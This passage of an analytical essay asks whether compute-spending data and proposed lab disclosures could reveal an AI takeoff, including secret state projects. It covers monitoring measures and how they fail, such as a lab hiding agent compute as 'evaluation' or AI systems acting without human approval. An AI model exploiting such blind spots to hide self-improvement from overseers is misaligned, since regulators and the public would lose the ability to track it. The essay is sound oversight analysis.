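The lab would shift chips toward research, and its revenue would grow no faster than before. Rents and guidance would respond only if investors gave it money for more chips. Otherwise, recorded spending would follow the old plan throughout. Outsiders might learn of the acceleration from unusual results in programming or mathematics. If the lab published accounts, they could also see its revenue per chip fall, but they would probably conclude that it had weak products and too many chips.

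So spending data would miss most of this takeoff, assuming neither customers nor investors will pay for it. That assumption is most likely to fail for programming, because a lab whose AI excels at improving its own code can sell that skill. Investors who had seen the lab's internal results could also fund a large purchase. Spending would then rise well ahead of revenue, and outsiders might mistake the rise for a bubble.

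### A secret or state-run project

A government that wanted its own takeoff could buy chips through an ordinary company, rent them under a contract whose name doesn't reveal their purpose, or take over a data center that a company had already built. In the last case, no new spending would appear in the data, because the company's purchase would already be in older accounts.

A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would have about 3% of the world total, which Stanford HAI (2026) reports as 17.1 million. The uncertainty range in Epoch's estimate of Google DeepMind's compute alone is three times the project's size. Company accounts also cover the world's chips unevenly. According to Epoch AI, the five largest owners' share grew from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, leaving about five million H100-equivalents with everyone else.

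Physical evidence would be more useful than financial evidence. If the project used as much power per unit of compute as OpenAI's data centers, it would need a little over half a gigawatt. Satellite images could show a site of that size, and its power supply would be hard to hide, but the site would look like any other large data center.

Spending data would therefore probably miss a secret project of this size, and analysts would most likely mistake its chips for commercial demand. This assumes that the project can use chips already in the market. A crash program to build many gigawatts of capacity would raise rents, take chips away from companies with published plans and probably force some of them to cut their guidance. Investigators might also notice that chipmakers had sold far more chips than the known owners held, but probably too late to serve as a warning.

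### False alarms and false reassurance

A simple rule for detecting a takeoff would have signaled one in summer 2026. Suppose the rule was to announce a takeoff if one-year H100 rents rose by 30% within a quarter and the hyperscalers then raised their capital spending forecasts by 10%. Rents rose by about 32% between January and March, and by July the three hyperscalers with firm forecasts had raised them by about 10%.

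The increase was probably a false alarm. Higher memory prices and customers' demand for agents explain much of it, and in September Cunningham and colleagues still thought the research loop was too weak to sustain itself. Lab records showing that research had sped up far more than they estimated would mean the alarm was real.

A spending slump could hide a takeoff, since a lab can run one on the chips it has while hyperscalers cut their budgets. Nervous lenders can stop construction, and so can local politics. Cunningham and colleagues relay The Economist's count of at least 20 US data center projects canceled over local opposition in the first three months of 2026. The same source puts cancellations over three years at $85 billion, which is less than a tenth of what the nine largest cloud providers expect to spend in 2026 alone. A cancellation reduces the available compute only from the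 date the project would have opened.

Falling spending would wrongly reassure an observer as long as the lab can pay for its existing chips and doesn't urgently need more. If the lab can't pay for them or urgently needs more, the slump could end the takeoff, and the observer would be right to relax.

| Case | Early warning | Confirmation during the takeoff | Confirmation afterward | Most likely misreading |
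|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast explosion inside one lab | None | None | Weak, from later chip orders | Business as usual |
| Explosion that reaches customers | New models and prices; rents could go either way | Usage and revenue; guidance only if the takeoff is slow | Good, if customers find new uses | A glut or a price war |
| Takeoff short of compute | One-year rents, within weeks | Commitments and guidance, from late April | Good, from recorded spending | A shortage due to customers |
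| Takeoff that speeds up chipmaking | Orders for factory equipment | Good, from several years of accounts | Strong | An ordinary boom, or the end of one if budgets stay flat |
| Acceleration in research skills alone | None, unless investors pay for chips | Weak, from falling revenue per chip | Weak | Weak products and too many chips |
| Secret or state-run project | Perhaps unexplained demand for power | Unlikely | Possible, from a gap between chip sales and known holdings | Commercial demand |
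| Boom without a takeoff | Misleading, because rents and guidance rise | Misleading, because spending rises | Research records show no acceleration | A takeoff |
| Slump during a takeoff | Misleading, because rents and guidance fall | Misleading, because spending falls | New models appear despite the slump | No takeoff |

### Compute in published scenarios

Cunningham and colleagues describe Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023) as an early formal model of AI takeoff. Growth in compute is central to the model, and investment supplies much of that growth, so an observer could expect to see that kind of takeoff in spending. The software explosion in Eth and Davidson's report two years later could happen without any spending that an observer could see.

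*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research during a continuing hardware boom. In its *Compute Forecast*, the leading company's compute grows 40-fold by December 2027, or 3.4-fold a year. The world's stock of compute grows about tenfold, or 2.25-fold a year, and the company's share of that stock grows about fourfold.

Actual growth in 2025 was faster than both. The world's stock tripled and OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold, so each ended the year about a third higher than the scenario's growth rates would imply. An observer who treated any growth above the scenario's as a sign of a takeoff would have raised a false alarm in the scenario's first year. The same observer could also miss a real takeoff, because compute grows more slowly during the scenario's takeoff than the world's compute did in 2025, when there was no takeoff.

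Data on how the leading company uses its chips would be more informative than a count of them. In the scenario, AI companies move compute from serving customers and initial training to later training, generating synthetic data and automated research. Observers would need figures for each use to check this part of the forecast, and capital budgets don't contain them.

Agreement between scenarios adds less evidence than it may seem to. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* extends a projection of world compute to 2031 but draws heavily on *AI 2027*, so a mistake in the older forecast could carry over into the newer one.

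Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* takes existing trends as its baseline and argues that exponential growth in compute and investment can continue until 2030. It lists substantial automation of research among the most credible reasons the trends might break, along with investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy. Several of these could happen together and offset each other. If automated research raised demand by a fifth while a power shortage cut deliveries by a sixth, spending would stay roughly on trend.

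Labs already plan to expand quickly, which makes small departures even harder to see. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI forecasts internally that its data center capacity will reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. Even 10 gigawatts at the end of 2027 would imply growth of about 20% every two and a half months. A 20% increase in capacity for automated research would therefore look much like a data center opening one quarter early.

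### What labs could disclose about their compute

Forethought argues that tracking a software intelligence explosion would require continuously monitoring companies' research and evaluating the most powerful systems they use internally. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that could help. Two of them directly concern money and compute, and they would perform very differently in the cases above.

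One is the capital share of research spending, which companies could calculate from their existing accounts:

capital share = compute costs for research / total research spending.

Suppose a lab spends $3 billion on research compute and $1 billion on staff and everything else, giving it a capital share of 75%. If it moves $1 billion of compute from experiments to agents, the share is still 75%, even though the lab has automated a large part of its research. If chip rents rise by a third and the lab changes nothing, the share rises to 80%. The measure would therefore miss a takeoff on existing chips and could give a false alarm during a chip shortage. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that bigger training runs, changes in compute prices and waste can all raise the share.

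The other measure is how a lab divides its compute among training, experiments, internal agents and customers. In the invented lab from earlier, internal agents used 0.2% as many chips as customers before the shift and 20% as many afterward. Chan and colleagues suggest this comparison because it can help separate automation from a company's general growth. Of all their measures, this one would best reveal a fast explosion on existing chips or an acceleration in research skills alone.

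It has weaknesses too. More efficient agents need fewer chips, so their share could fall even as they did more research. Companies may also categorize work differently, and a company that wanted to hide its automation could count agents that check experiments as "evaluation". Chan and colleagues suggest software that labels each computing job, but someone outside the company would have to check the labels.

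The main drawback is that a competitor could learn from the distribution how much compute a lab has and how productively the lab uses it, so Chan and colleagues rate the measure as highly sensitive. Companies have been disclosing less. In 2024, many stopped publishing how much compute they used for initial training, and Stanford HAI reports that frontier labs no longer publish the number of parameters in their models.

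Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect secrets but make a change at one lab harder to detect. If one of five equally large labs raised its agents' share of research compute from 1% to 20% and the others stayed at 1%, the industry's share would rise only to about 5%. A regulator would need each lab's figures to see that one lab had made such a large change.

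Another of their measures is a list of the actions a lab's AI systems may take without human approval, such as starting a large training run. A three-month explosion would probably require broad permissions, because people couldn't review every step in time. But staff may not follow the written rules, and a detailed list could help an attacker. The number of human researchers is easier to report but less informative, since a lab may keep hiring until AI can do almost everything.

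Even accurate figures could arrive late. Chan and colleagues warn that many of their measures show automation only after it has happened. They also describe a lab that has automated nearly all its research but still depends on people for one task, such as setting the direction. Automating that last task could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the figures.

### A threshold for research agents

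Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to report the share of research spending that goes to inference. In their model, this share gives an estimate of how close a lab is to a self-sustaining acceleration.

Suppose a lab divides its budget so that the last dollar spent on agents, experiments or staff produces the same amount of research. Then 1% more AI labor raises research effort by 1% times the agents' share of spending. One more point of AI capability is worth roughly 15% to 30% more AI labor, so

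gain in research effort per point ≈ (15% to 30%) × agents' share of research spending.

To reach the 15% threshold, agents would have to take up between half and all of the research budget. The faster estimate of algorithmic progress lowers the threshold to about 7%, so a quarter to half of the budget would be enough.

The formula also casts doubt on the figure of 9% per point, which came from a survey of Anthropic's staff. A gain that large would mean that agents already took 30% to 60% of research spending. OpenAI's published figures on agent use suggest a much smaller share at OpenAI. Either the survey overstated the benefit, or labs still use far fewer agents than would be worthwhile. The second explanation is plausible when agent use doubles every month, and if it is right, the formula underestimates the effect of better AI.

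A lab could change the reported share by valuing its agents' work at cost rather than at list price, so an outside evaluator would need the number of chip-hours as well as the dollar amount.

Cunningham and colleagues would also use labs' total research spending to improve estimates of the return to research. Converting spending into research effort requires adjusting for changes in the prices of research inputs, but no standard index combines wages, which don't fall, with compute prices, which fall rapidly. The calculation also assumes steady growth in efficiency, so it would become unreliable in a takeoff.

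### Required public tracking

In a September 2026 report, OpenAI wrote that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI development accelerates further AI development. Fortune described the report as unusually detailed about automation inside a leading lab, but the report did not give the total number of chips OpenAI uses for research agents.

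OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) sets out how a US law might work. Companies would publish reports on their progress toward self-improvement, with redactions to protect security and trade secrets. They would share measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, and certified outside assessors would make periodic checks. The assessors would also examine highly capable systems that a company uses only internally, which matters because a lab in a takeoff might not release its best model.

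The redactions could remove the most useful figures, since a lab could reasonably call its division of compute a trade secret. Giving those figures to CAISI would keep them from competitors, but the public would then depend on CAISI to warn of a takeoff. The proposal also does not specify how often technical assessments would occur. An annual check could miss a takeoff whose accelerating phase lasts three months, while monthly figures on compute use would give an assessor two or three chances to notice it.

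A critique from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes the blueprint as a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites, although the blueprint reads as a list of obligations. For example, reports can be compared only if they use agreed measures, and OpenAI itself says policymakers lack reliable ways to measure progress toward self-improvement. CAISI would need staff and money to develop these measures before it could enforce much.

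OpenAI's critics also question its motives. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes New York legislator Alex Bores, who pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. The blueprint calls for annual audits under federal law, but it also calls for Congress to override state laws on the same risks. If Congress never acted, opposition to state audits would leave less oversight than the blueprint proposes.

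Someone must also decide how to act on the figures. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have both published measures of research automation, but neither has proposed a level at which those measures would trigger limits. Without such a level, a company could report on time that its automated research had risen sharply, and still carry on as before.

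These proposals would do little to reveal a secret government project, because a government can exempt itself from its own reporting rules. OpenAI suggests that national AI safety institutes develop shared methods for checking whether countries keep to agreed safeguards. Those methods could help check declared projects, but finding an undeclared one would still depend on intelligence work and physical evidence such as power use.
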